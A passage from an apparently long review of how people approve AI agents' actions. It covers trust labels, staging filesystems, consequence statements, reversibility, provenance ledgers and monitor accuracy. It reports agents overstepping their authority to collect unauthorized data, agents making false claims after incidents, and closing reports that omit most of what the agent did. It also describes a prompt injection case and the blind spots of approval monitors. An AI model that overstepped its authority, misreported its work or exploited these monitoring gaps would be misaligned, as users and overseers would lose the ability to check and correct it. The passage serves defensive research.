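### PRUDENTIA asks about data as well as actions

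Michael and Roesner note that FIDES and CaMeL build their security policies into the system and give the individual user no say in them. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, lets the user override a policy during a task. It also gives the main model information about the labels and policies, so that the model can avoid planning actions that would be blocked.

When the model needs to read untrusted data, PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse the data, which makes it trusted and lets later actions go ahead. Or it can read the data without asking, and then the user must approve each consequential action that follows. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a trusted decision, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten jobs separately. If the agent only has to report what the email says, it can read the email without any approval.

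Kolluri and colleagues counted how often each design would have to ask the user during AgentDojo tasks without attacks. The counts below are averages over five runs of the whole set and include only tasks the agent completed. The agents ran on two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-5.

| Design | Requests, o3-mini | Tasks completed, o3-mini | Requests, GPT-5 | Tasks completed, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
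| Ask before every consequential action | 48.2 | 62.5% | 52.0 | 72.3% |
| Labels, with no hidden data | 32.4 | 62.5% | 40.4 | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 64.3% | 41.3 | 78.9% |
| PRUDENTIA | 16.4 | 69.8% | 7.3 | 80.0% |

Labels alone removed only a third of the requests with o3-mini and under a quarter with GPT-5, which gives some idea of how much label creep reduces their benefit. PRUDENTIA did far better with GPT-5, but its advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, it made 23.8 requests compared with 7.8 for FIDES, though it also completed somewhat more tasks.

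No real person answered these requests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the user would approve the calls needed to finish a task and stop any that came from an attack. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, casts doubt on the second assumption. That assumption matters even more for endorsement, because one wrong answer lets through everything that follows. A person who endorses a long email has to notice a single bad instruction among ten good ones, before the agent has proposed anything that might look odd.

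Although PRUDENTIA lets users endorse data in advance, Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let them release private data in advance, because whether it is right to share something depends on the situation. The same objection applies to endorsement, at least when money is involved. It may be fine to trust a plumber's email for the date of a visit but foolish to trust it for bank account details.

Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the request to future work, but they expect that showing labels and the origin of data would help people decide. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that none of 21 agent products let users see or set trust labels, although eight of the research papers they reviewed proposed some form of labelling. Their explanation for the lack of adoption is that labelling requires users to reason about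 the origin of data in unfamiliar, technical terms. This is a strong objection to asking users to assign labels, but a much weaker one to showing them a line such as "from an email received today".

### Do people use information about origin?

Web browsers have tried something similar with extended validation certificates. A website's owner could get one by passing a check of its legal identity, and the browser would then show the organisation's name and country beside the web address. A fake bank might copy the real bank's pages, but it could not easily get the bank's name to appear beside the address.

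*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested the name indicator by hiding it from some users of Google's Chrome browser and leaving it visible to a control group. If people relied on the name, those who could no longer see it should have behaved more cautiously. Hiding it left most measures of behaviour unchanged, in an experiment many orders of magnitude larger than any earlier study of these indicators. Changing how the browser highlighted the web address did not significantly help people detect fake sites either.

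Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, cite earlier research in which only 32% of participants looked at the address bar. Their own study found that people were confident they could tell whose site they were on from its address, yet various tricks with the address fooled them. An email address in an approval request is open to the same tricks, so labelling it "an address you have not dealt with before" is safer than showing the address alone.

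Another weakness of the certificate indicator was that it appeared when things were in order, so the sign of danger was its absence. In their presentation of the study, Thompson and colleagues compare a car's "check engine" light with a light that says "engine OK". Drivers would hardly notice if the second one went out. An approval request should instead highlight the account number that came from a stranger, and show sources that raise no concern in plain type or leave them out.

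There are two reasons to expect better results with agents. The browser indicator sat at the edge of the screen while people were focused on the page, whereas an approval request has already stopped the work and requires an answer. A source line can also point to one particular detail, while the certificate identified only the site's owner. But people can click through a request without reading it, and they will probably get as used to a line that appears on every request as they did to the organisation's name.

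The approval study by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to testing this directly. Its 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version of the screen, each decided on six harmful and six safe requests. One version showed the exact details of the action. Another added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done so far. With this added information, the share of harmful requests approved fell from 43.3% to 32.5%, and the share of safe requests approved fell from 90.0% to 87.5%. The median decision time rose from 23.4 to 38.6 seconds.

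This suggests that background information helps but takes people somewhat longer. But the second version added the instructions and the whole history together, so the improvement may have nothing to do with showing the source of any particular item. With 20 people in each group, part of the improvement may also be due to chance.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) gives some guidance on how to word a source line and how long to make it. Eight people checked a model's answers about documents, with or without the passages behind each answer. When the software selected the passages, they said the amount of information was right 82% of the time. They found long passages hard to interpret even when every part was necessary, and they wanted the key words highlighted. Without any passages, they often searched the document for keywords. However, they worked at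 their own pace, and no action was waiting for their approval. None of these studies showed people the same approval request with and without a source line, so it is unknown how many would stop at an account number marked "from an email received today".

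## Showing what a single action will do

A reviewer can know who requested a command without knowing what it will do. "Run python3 setup.py" looks like a routine step in installing software, but the script could contain any code, including code that deletes files or copies passwords. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives this example in a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 identify a flaw that nobody had yet shown to cause harm.

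User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the request showed a command that did not reveal its effect. The reports show that some people approved harmful commands they had no fair chance of judging. The counts don't measure how often approval requests mislead people, since users mostly post about their agents when something has gone wrong.

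A longer command can be just as hard to judge. When a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file, Codex requested permission to run a chain of commands that would check for the file, make the change and search for the result. The longest command Codex wrote in the tests by Zhong and colleagues was 330 characters long.

Software that inspects commands also has difficulty telling what they will do. A filter that blocks rm, the usual command for deleting files, will miss unlink, find -delete and Python's os.remove, which also delete them. The same command can also have different effects depending on its details and the machine it runs on. The harness has to work out the effect to give the reviewer something to judge.

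### Previewing an effect without causing it

In a dry run, a program lists what it would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. *ChainClaw* (2026) builds a similar step into an agent for blockchain transactions, which nobody can reverse once they go through. Its harness simulates every transaction, and the agent has to plan again if the outcome is unsafe. If the transaction passes this check and a further safety check, the user sees a plain-language preview of the expected result and the fee before signing.

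Many programs have no dry-run option, and a malicious script could list harmless changes and then make different ones. An accurate simulation can also go out of date. If a currency's price changes between the simulation and the transaction, the user may receive less than the simulation showed.

A before-and-after comparison shows the old and new versions of whatever the agent would change. It works well when the agent edits a file with the harness's own editing tool, because the harness has both versions before it saves anything. With a shell command, the harness usually can't show the new version until the command has run. Even a complete comparison may not help the reviewer if it covers 4,000 lines, or if one of three changed lines points a program at a different database whose address the reviewer doesn't recognise.

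The harness can also look up what the names in a request refer to. "Email the team" might mean 9 people or 412, and "delete *.log" might match 12 files or 3,000. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". In the shell, that symbol means the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory. A request to "delete /home/maria, which contains 61,000 files" would have made the mistake obvious.

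A general label for the tool cannot replace this lookup. Yan built software that uses a tool's name and description to assign it to categories such as spending or deleting. The software doesn't inspect the details of each call, so it can identify a tool that spends money but can't distinguish a $5 payment from a $5,000 one.

A lookup can fail too. The harness may not have permission to see who is on a mailing list, or it may pick the wrong contact when two are called Sam. It also can't predict who will forward the message.

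Any of these previews can be out of date by the time the action runs. OpenClaw's harness rejects a call that changes after approval, but an unchanged call can still have a different effect. For example, "delete *.log" might match 12 files when the reviewer approves it and 300 when it runs. The harness should therefore save the list of 12 files with the approval and ask again if the command would delete anything else.

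### Running the command in a staging copy

A more thorough preview runs the command but keeps its changes out of the real files until someone accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that does this.

When an agent's command changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the new version, so it can keep working as though the change were real. YoloFS records each change in a journal and by default takes a snapshot after every command. The agent gets a summary of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and it can go back to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. The agent can't commit its own changes, so at the end the user reviews the overall changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them.

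Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS pauses when a command tries to open a protected file and asks the user about that file. If an installation script tries to read the key that gives access to the user's servers, the request names the key. The user can judge this request far more easily than a request to run the script. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex asked the user in all 11, but its requests showed the commands without their hidden effects, so Zhong and colleagues did not count them as successes.

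With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. In one of these, a release script deleted the source folder after copying it, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The real files remained safe because YoloFS held the changes for the user to review. But there was no user in the test, so the result shows only that a reviewer would have had a chance to stop the damage. A reviewer might have accepted the changes too, since changes that seem reasonable to an agent may also seem reasonable to a person.

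A second test used 112 routine file tasks. Claude Code stopped for the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and completed nearly all the tasks either way. Codex also averaged 0.4 by running commands in a restricted environment first. A script answered every request by choosing "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again", so the test measures how often each system interrupts people, not how well people answer. It counts only interruptions the agent needed in order to continue, which appears to leave out the user's final review.

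YoloFS stages only changes to files, so if a script running in it sends an email or calls a payment service, the email and the payment are real. Zhong and colleagues exclude such systems from their design. Some of these systems have their own way to stage an action, such as saving an email as a draft, but many do not.

Staged changes can also become outdated. If the user edits the original file while the agent's version is waiting, committing that version could overwrite the user's work. Before the user commits, the harness should check whether the original has changed since the session began and show any differences.

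### What the request should state

A preview can produce more detail than anyone wants to read, so the request should include a short consequence statement that describes the effect in terms the reviewer can judge without understanding the command. The statement needs to cover what will change, how much, who will be affected, and whether the change can be undone and until when.

The first field should give the state before and after the action. "Changes the sharing settings" is much less useful than "Anyone with the link will be able to read this folder, which only you can open now." *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a system for web agents that records both states, along with the trigger, the supporting evidence and whether the effect is reversible. The system also separates an action that causes an outcome from one that only makes it possible later. For example, adding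 a flight to a basket doesn't buy it, and a request that described adding and buying in the same way would alarm people for no reason. Some effects depend on earlier steps, so a request needs to describe more than the current action to explain them.

The second field gives a number, such as the total price with fees or the count of files. The third should include people other than the user, such as an email's recipients or everyone whose meeting moves when a shared calendar changes. The fourth should give the deadline for undoing the action, if there is one, because a user who sees only "reversible" may not know that the refund period ends tonight.

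Take "Run python3 setup.py" again. In one of the tasks set by Zhong and colleagues, a setup script replaced a project's settings with those meant for live use. Suppose that a harness runs a similar script in a staging copy with the network blocked. It could then show the following, in which the details are invented:

| Field | Consequence statement |
|---|---|
| What changes | Replaces the settings in config.json and .env. Your program will connect to the live customer database instead of your test database. |
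| How much | 2 files replaced, 14 settings changed, no files deleted |
| Who is affected | Only you at first, then customers once you start the program |
| Can you undo it? | You can restore both files until you delete the saved copies. This will not reverse any changes the program makes to customer data. |
| Not known | The script tried to contact an outside server. The harness blocked it, so the script may do more when connected. |

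A reviewer who wanted to install a program on a laptop would now have a clear reason to refuse. The last row matters because leaving it blank would suggest that the harness had found nothing else. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking each claimed consequence to its evidence and marking where evidence is missing. The harness can count files from its own records, but recognising the customer database takes some interpretation, so the request should let the reviewer see the old and new database addresses.

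### Reversibility has more than two values

The undo field is the hardest to fill in. Yan's consequence categories draw on *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), which classifies what an agent's actions on a phone can do to the user and other people. The first version of its scheme had three levels of reversibility, depending on whether an action could be undone instantly, in several steps, or only with outside help. Twelve specialists discussed the scheme in workshops and concluded that reversibility was far more complicated, and the final version has five levels. The examples below come from the paper, and the last column shows how a request might express each one.

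| Reversibility | Example | What the request could state |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | Switching on dark mode | You can switch this back at any time. |
| Several steps | Deleting an account that the owner can restore | You can restore the account after proving that you own it. |
| Several steps within a time limit | Sending a message that the app can retract | You can retract this for 2 minutes. |
| Different at each stage | Ordering a product | You can cancel until it ships. After that, you must return it. |
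| Only with outside help | Deleting an account that the owner cannot restore | Only customer service can restore this account. |

Zhang and colleagues also classify what remains after a reversal. Undoing a formatting change restores the document completely, but undoing an edit to a shared document may leave the edit in the document's history. Cancelling an order may send more emails. The recipient of a retracted message may already have read it.

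Even trained people often disagree about how reversible an action is. Two annotators labelled each recorded action, and they agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, though they agreed on the overall level of impact 95.0% of the time. A third annotator settled disagreements. The language models that Zhang and colleagues tested matched the final reversibility label between 47% and 67% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. Those models date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Some of the mismatches are probably due to errors in the labels, since the annotators disagreed so often.

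The models also tended to overstate the impact of actions. One version of GPT-4 rated clearing a calculator's empty history as having significant impact. An agent that often made this mistake would fill its requests with unnecessary warnings.

It is therefore risky to let a model fill in the undo field from general knowledge. A harness should take the deadline from the shop's cancellation terms or the messaging app's settings, and write "not known" if it can't find one. A reviewer who wrongly believes an action is reversible has less reason to check it than one who doesn't know whether it is.

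### Wording changes what people understand

Early research on phone permissions showed that an accurate statement can still mislead people. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the screen that Android then showed users before they installed an app. It listed each permission in a small label under a large category heading. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during a given installation, and many of those asked about specific permissions did not understand them. Of 302 people who answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed, eight got all three right.

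Many errors came from reading too much into a permission. Android put the heading "Services that cost you money" above the permission to call phone numbers directly. Thirty people correctly answered that it let an app place calls, but 27 thought it let the app charge their credit card. In interviews with 25 other people about apps on their own phones, 29% of the descriptions were too broad. Felt and colleagues attributed nearly all of these to the headings, which is plausible, but they did not test a screen without them.

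People could also see the same screen and miss something the app was able to do. Felt and colleagues asked the 25 people whether their chosen app could send text messages without their knowledge, and nine answered correctly. Of the four whose app could, three said it couldn't. One of those three had looked at the heading about services that cost money and took it to mean internet data and phone calls.

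Android later began to ask for permissions while people were using an app, with short messages about groups of permissions. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* that only 6.1% of survey respondents could work out everything these groups allowed from the text on Android and Apple phones. One Android message asked whether an app could "make and manage phone calls". Agreeing also let the app read the phone's unique identification number, which people could not have known from the message.

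Shen and colleagues then tested five kinds of extra information. People found it most helpful to know about an app's background access, and least helpful to know how often other users had granted the permission. Negative messages about an app were more likely to affect decisions than positive ones. But they may not have led to better decisions, since a frightening message can also put people off a harmless app.

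An approval request can be more specific than these permissions. A permission has to cover everything an app might do later, so designers have to use general terms. An approval request covers one action, and the harness often has the recipient and amount. "Pay $480 to a new account" leaves much less to guess than "Spend money," which would lead to the same errors as Android's heading.

### Asking first or making the action reversible

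If software can fully reverse an action, it may be better to let it run and show the reviewer the result. The reviewer then judges what happened instead of a prediction, and can look at twenty related changes together instead of answering twenty requests. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners care whether they can undo an agent's action and whether they can work out afterwards what happened, and a staging copy lets them do both.

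*CASEL* (2026) makes this split explicit. It can send reversible changes to a sandbox (an isolated copy) and reserves human approval for irreversible actions with serious estimated consequences. Its evaluation is a simulation without real reviewers or agents, in which 28% of actions are reversible changes, 14% are irreversible and the rest only read data. Every simulated action also has a known class, whereas the annotators who worked for Zhang and colleagues often could not agree on how to classify an action.

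The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how much undo could help. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% involved deleting them, and 17% involved leaking secrets. Staging could in principle reverse the first two kinds, but it can't undo a leak. Few of these users had such protection, however. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the cases involved permanent loss and only 31% were easy to repair.

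Undo is also a poor substitute for approval when other people may act on the result. A company can correct a wrong price on its website, but it may have to honour the orders that customers placed in the meantime.

People may notice a problem too late to undo the action that caused it. Most affected users in the reports noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% remained unaware. Security researchers reported the cases in this last group, which usually involved secretly copied passwords. Users could seldom rely on the agent to tell them what had happened. Where its reaction was known, it carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of cases and made false claims about the events in another 11%.

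The backup must also be out of the agent's reach. Many programmers rely on Git, which stores past versions of a project, but it keeps that history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Git also leaves out files the user has told it to ignore, which often contain secrets.

Somebody also has to find a mistake before it can be reversed, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often missed defects in finished code. A user who only glances at a long list of staged changes before committing them gains little from the staging.

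The harness can delay some irreversible actions so that the user can still cancel them for a while. For the plumber's bill, it could schedule the payment for the next morning, which would give the user time to call the plumber about the new account number and cancel if necessary. Once the money has been sent, getting it back may depend on whoever owns that account.

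## Showing effects that build up over several steps

An accurate description of an action can omit what makes the action wrong if the problem began several steps earlier. Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One of the documents, a vendor's note, contains a prompt injection. After reading it, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to email that file to the auditor.

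Every detail of that request looks fine, because the user let the agent send email, approved the auditor as a recipient and expects a report to go out. But the auditor would receive the rows that the user meant to withhold. Hossain and colleagues, who devised this example, call it a cumulative authorization failure, in which a permitted action completes something the user forbade. A reviewer can spot this failure only by connecting the attachment to earlier steps, whereas a payment to a forbidden recipient is visible in the request alone.

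The same thing can happen without an attacker. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks with both a permitted route and a tempting shortcut beyond the agent's authority. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting unauthorized data early in the task. In one example, the user wants a draft of a follow-up email, and the agent searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox for extra material. A later request to send the email would not show those searches. The tasks were designed to tempt the agents, so these rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

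Small disclosures can also add up to more than the user agreed to. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, ran an agent 60 times on a calendar task that limited how much it could disclose in total. Each step passed its own check, but the agent exceeded the limit in 22 runs. Comparing each action with the task's purpose barely helped, and the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of another 60 runs. Tracking the total prevented every failure and blocked no harmless runs. A different agent never exceeded the limit, so the risk depends on the model as well as the checks.

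Commercial products mostly leave this tracking to the user. Four of the five agents that Michael and Roesner examined in mid-2026 relied at least sometimes on frequent approval requests for single actions.

### A record of where each file came from

Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger to track these cumulative effects for the reviewer. It relies on the independent recorder described earlier, which also notes which files each tool call involved and where the data came from. The agent's own reports would leave out too much. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that an agent's closing report mentioned only about one in eleven of its actions.

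The harness uses these records to build a graph of how files are related. A link can mean that one file derives from another, that the agent copied a file somewhere, or that someone gained access to it. When the agent writes a new file z′ from inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file keeps the ancestry of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the set of sources that z was derived from. If the agent makes report.csv from a list of vendors and a table of raw invoice rows, both stay in the file's set of sources, even if the agent later renames the file or merges it into another. The rule is similar to the one for trust labels, but it also keeps track of the particular sources.

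Before a consequential action a, a monitor combines the action with the recorded state S to work out the overall effect, Φ(S, a). It then compares that effect with the user's policy P and gives one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unknown | The record is not complete enough to judge a |
| Violation | Φ(S, a) breaks P |
| Allowed | Neither of the above |

The "unknown" verdict prevents an action from passing because the recorder missed something. But the monitor checks for gaps first, so it may return "unknown" even when the rest of the record already proves a violation. The reviewer should therefore see any known violation along with the gap.

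Ancestry alone isn't enough to decide the invoice case. The agent has to compute the totals from the raw rows, so a file containing only totals has the same ancestry as the file the user forbade. The monitor must also check whether the agent added the rows up or copied them, and Hossain and colleagues' policy check covers how the agent derived the file. Checking this is straightforward for a spreadsheet formula but much harder when a language model writes the summary, because the text may include individual amounts.

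The rule also spreads sensitive ancestry widely, which is the label creep described earlier. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents that remember everything they have handled. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the share of tool calls affected, but rearranging the team could not prevent the spread altogether. The simulation used randomly generated tasks and no language model, so it is weak evidence of how large the problem is in real systems. Dropping irrelevant ancestry would help, but there is some risk of dropping relevant ancestry too. *Sightline* removed half the label creep for an agent running on one small model, but it missed influences in 3.9% of episodes.

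### What the reviewer sees

The ledger's screen begins with the user's restriction, in the user's own words. Below it are the file's history and a card with the exact tool, file and recipient, and the approval is bound to that exact action. The combined effect appears directly above the buttons. Each claim is linked to evidence, so the reviewer can open the recorded events that support the combined effect.

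Binding the approval works much like OpenClaw's check that a call has not changed since the reviewer approved it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter version that also ties the approval to the evidence the reviewer saw and the policy version in force. The system blocks the action if the agent reached it by a path the approval does not cover.

Only a separate program holds the password or key for the action, since an agent that had it could skip the approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials. They tested their design on synthetic plans and records of past decisions. The results suggest that the design is feasible, but not that it improves anyone's decisions.

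In the invoice example, the statement of the combined effect begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the email would send it to the approved auditor. This isn't labeled a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction. The wording is ambiguous, because a harmless file of totals is also built from raw rows. "The attachment contains 214 individual invoice rows" would be clearer, if the harness had counted them.

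*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents a related system, GAAP, which tracks private data as the agent works and asks the user about each new disclosure. A typical question is whether the agent may email the contents of a certain file to a certain person. These questions also direct the user's attention to the data instead of the tool, but the user still has to remember any limits they set on the task.

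Some older evidence from intensive care supports combining information on one display. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, a review, describes an experiment in which 16 nurses had to decide which of two patients needed attention first. They decided faster and more accurately with displays that combined the readings than with a standard monitor and separate infusion pumps. Nine of them still preferred the conventional equipment, so preference may be a poor guide to which display works best.

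### How people decided with the ledger

The study described earlier, which compared exact details with a full log, also tested two other screens, the ledger and a conventional request with a short description of the action. Volunteers recruited through social media made 960 decisions across the four screens, in workflows of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing.

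| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

People using the ledger approved fewer than half as many harmful requests as those who saw only a short description. They also took twice as long, found the work more demanding and refused a few more of the safe requests. Nearly three quarters of the drop in harmful approvals came from adding the information, and the rest came from organising it into a ledger.

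The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them tests the new design. People approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger changed the unsafe approval rate by −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The data are compatible with a large improvement, no effect or a small increase in unsafe approvals. The comparison for safe requests is also uncertain, at −1.7 points with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5.

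There is better evidence that the ledger saves time compared with the log. The estimated saving was 5.4 seconds per decision, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds, but this estimate applies only to this set of scenarios. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister any of these analyses and describe them as exploratory.

The results for different kinds of violation also leave open which part of the screen helped. The groups below overlap, and each is small.

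| Kind of harmful request | Approved with the log | Approved with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the request itself | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Visible only from earlier steps | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| In a 12-step workflow | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Dependent on a chain across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The ledger improved results by about 9 points for violations that only earlier steps reveal and by 7.5 points for violations visible in the request itself. Because these gains are similar, much of the improvement may have come from the clearer layout or the prominent restriction rather than from stating the combined effect.

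People did not get better at catching violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain of intermediate files, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. With the log, people already approved these requests less often than harmful requests overall, so there was less room for improvement. With only 30 decisions per screen, a real improvement could also have gone undetected.

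### How well the monitor finds violations

The reviewers in this study saw correct statements, but in practice the monitor has to detect the violation first. Hossain and colleagues tested it separately on 120 workflow points where the next action would break the user's policy and 120 where it would not. It identified 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on the harmless actions. The cases were five scripted variants of each of 24 attacks, so they are less varied than the same number of unrelated cases would be.

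The monitor found 38 of 40 violations that were visible in the request and 69 of 80 that depended on earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which mattered for the second group:

| Version of the monitor | Violations found, of 80 that depended on earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Complete | 69 |
| Without ancestry links | 48 |
| Without any accumulated state | 16 |
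| Without comparison with the user's policy | 30 |
| Complete, with attacks adapted to it | 60 |
| Complete, with partial records | 51 |

Removing the comparison with the policy also raised the number of false alarms from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases, so general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor replacement for the user's own restriction. The result with partial records may be closest to everyday use, because many tools do not report everything they do.

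The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 malicious runs with each of two small models, blocking both violations and unknown cases cut runs with harmful effects from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. But with partial records, the agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the unknown cases to a person with the missing evidence clearly marked, which would avoid blocking so much legitimate work. They have not tested whether people would judge those cases well.

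### Violations that one run cannot reveal

Even a complete record of one run cannot show every violation. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. The user is free at both times in both runs, so each offer is acceptable on its own. But the choice of time depends on the private reason, and someone who saw enough offers might work it out.

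The rule against this requires the assistant to disclose the same thing in any two runs that have the same request and the same free and busy times. A single run can't break the rule, because a violation takes two runs with different disclosures. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will therefore miss every violation of this kind. The same limit applies to the ledger and its reviewer, because the ledger covers only one run.

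Nine language models also reviewed such cases one action at a time. Eight never objected, and the ninth objected in 3 of 30 trials, but it also objected in 1 of 30 harmless trials. When the models could compare both runs, eight caught every case and the other caught 17 of 30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak the private reason in a separate test of 80 scheduling episodes, so the gap in monitoring does not necessarily mean that leaks are common. The simplest protection is to give the agent a calendar without the reasons, though this also removes information that might help it choose a better time.

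### When the combined statement is wrong

If the monitor had missed the raw rows, a statement such as "The attachment contains only summary totals" would be very persuasive, because the reviewer would see the user's restriction and an apparent confirmation that the agent had followed it on the same screen. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but incorrect statement could cause the automation bias that the ledger is supposed to reduce.

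Research on prescribing software shows how serious this could be. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 medical students prescribed for simulated patients, with one dangerous prescription hidden in each case. The students missed 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions without alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software warned about a safe drug instead of the dangerous one, they missed 77.8% of the dangerous prescriptions and withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of cases.

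Lyell and colleagues had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the alerts against a built-in drug reference. Even so, the students did considerably worse with bad advice than with no advice. The misleading cases combined a missing alert with a false one, so we can't tell from the experiment how much harm a missing alert would do alone.

Links to evidence may limit the damage if people use them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on a model's wrong answers when the answers came with clickable sources. An approval screen could make checking even easier by showing three or four rows of report.csv beside the statement, since a reviewer would recognise individual invoices at a glance.

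The reviewer may also need to check the record. *LEDGER* (2026), a separate system for auditing an agent's work, lets people inspect how the software assembled its record, including any errors it made. This can help them tell a mistake by the agent from a mistake in the tracing, though few people would do it during an ordinary approval. Hossain and colleagues call for a study of how many deliberately wrong or incomplete statements reviewers catch.

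## Explanations, summaries and activity logs

A harness can show the agent's reasons for an action, a summary of its work so far, or a log of every step, in addition to the ledger's statement of the combined effect. This material can help reviewers judge a request, but it can also make a bad request look justified, so it is worth measuring both how often reviewers catch a mistake and how confident they feel when they miss one.

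### What people miss in an agent's log

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. The agent's log contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew how agents work.

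In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, list a cooking site's tuna appetizers, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could edit the plan or take over the browser at any time. Excluding runs that timed out or hit technical errors, the person and agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the appetizers in 5 of 10, and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12.

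The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, though the cart contained two.

Participants found the log long and repetitive, and several had doubts that they didn't pursue. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

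The second study tested three shorter designs, with the full log still available. Participants had to decide whether finished answers were correct. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design was a short text with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests.

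| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because the steps can look sensible even if the agent carried one out badly. But each design came with its own tasks, and people spent longest on the specification, so the design may not fully explain the differences. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One preferred the specification because the other two designs didn't show this.

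### Faster checking and more confident mistakes

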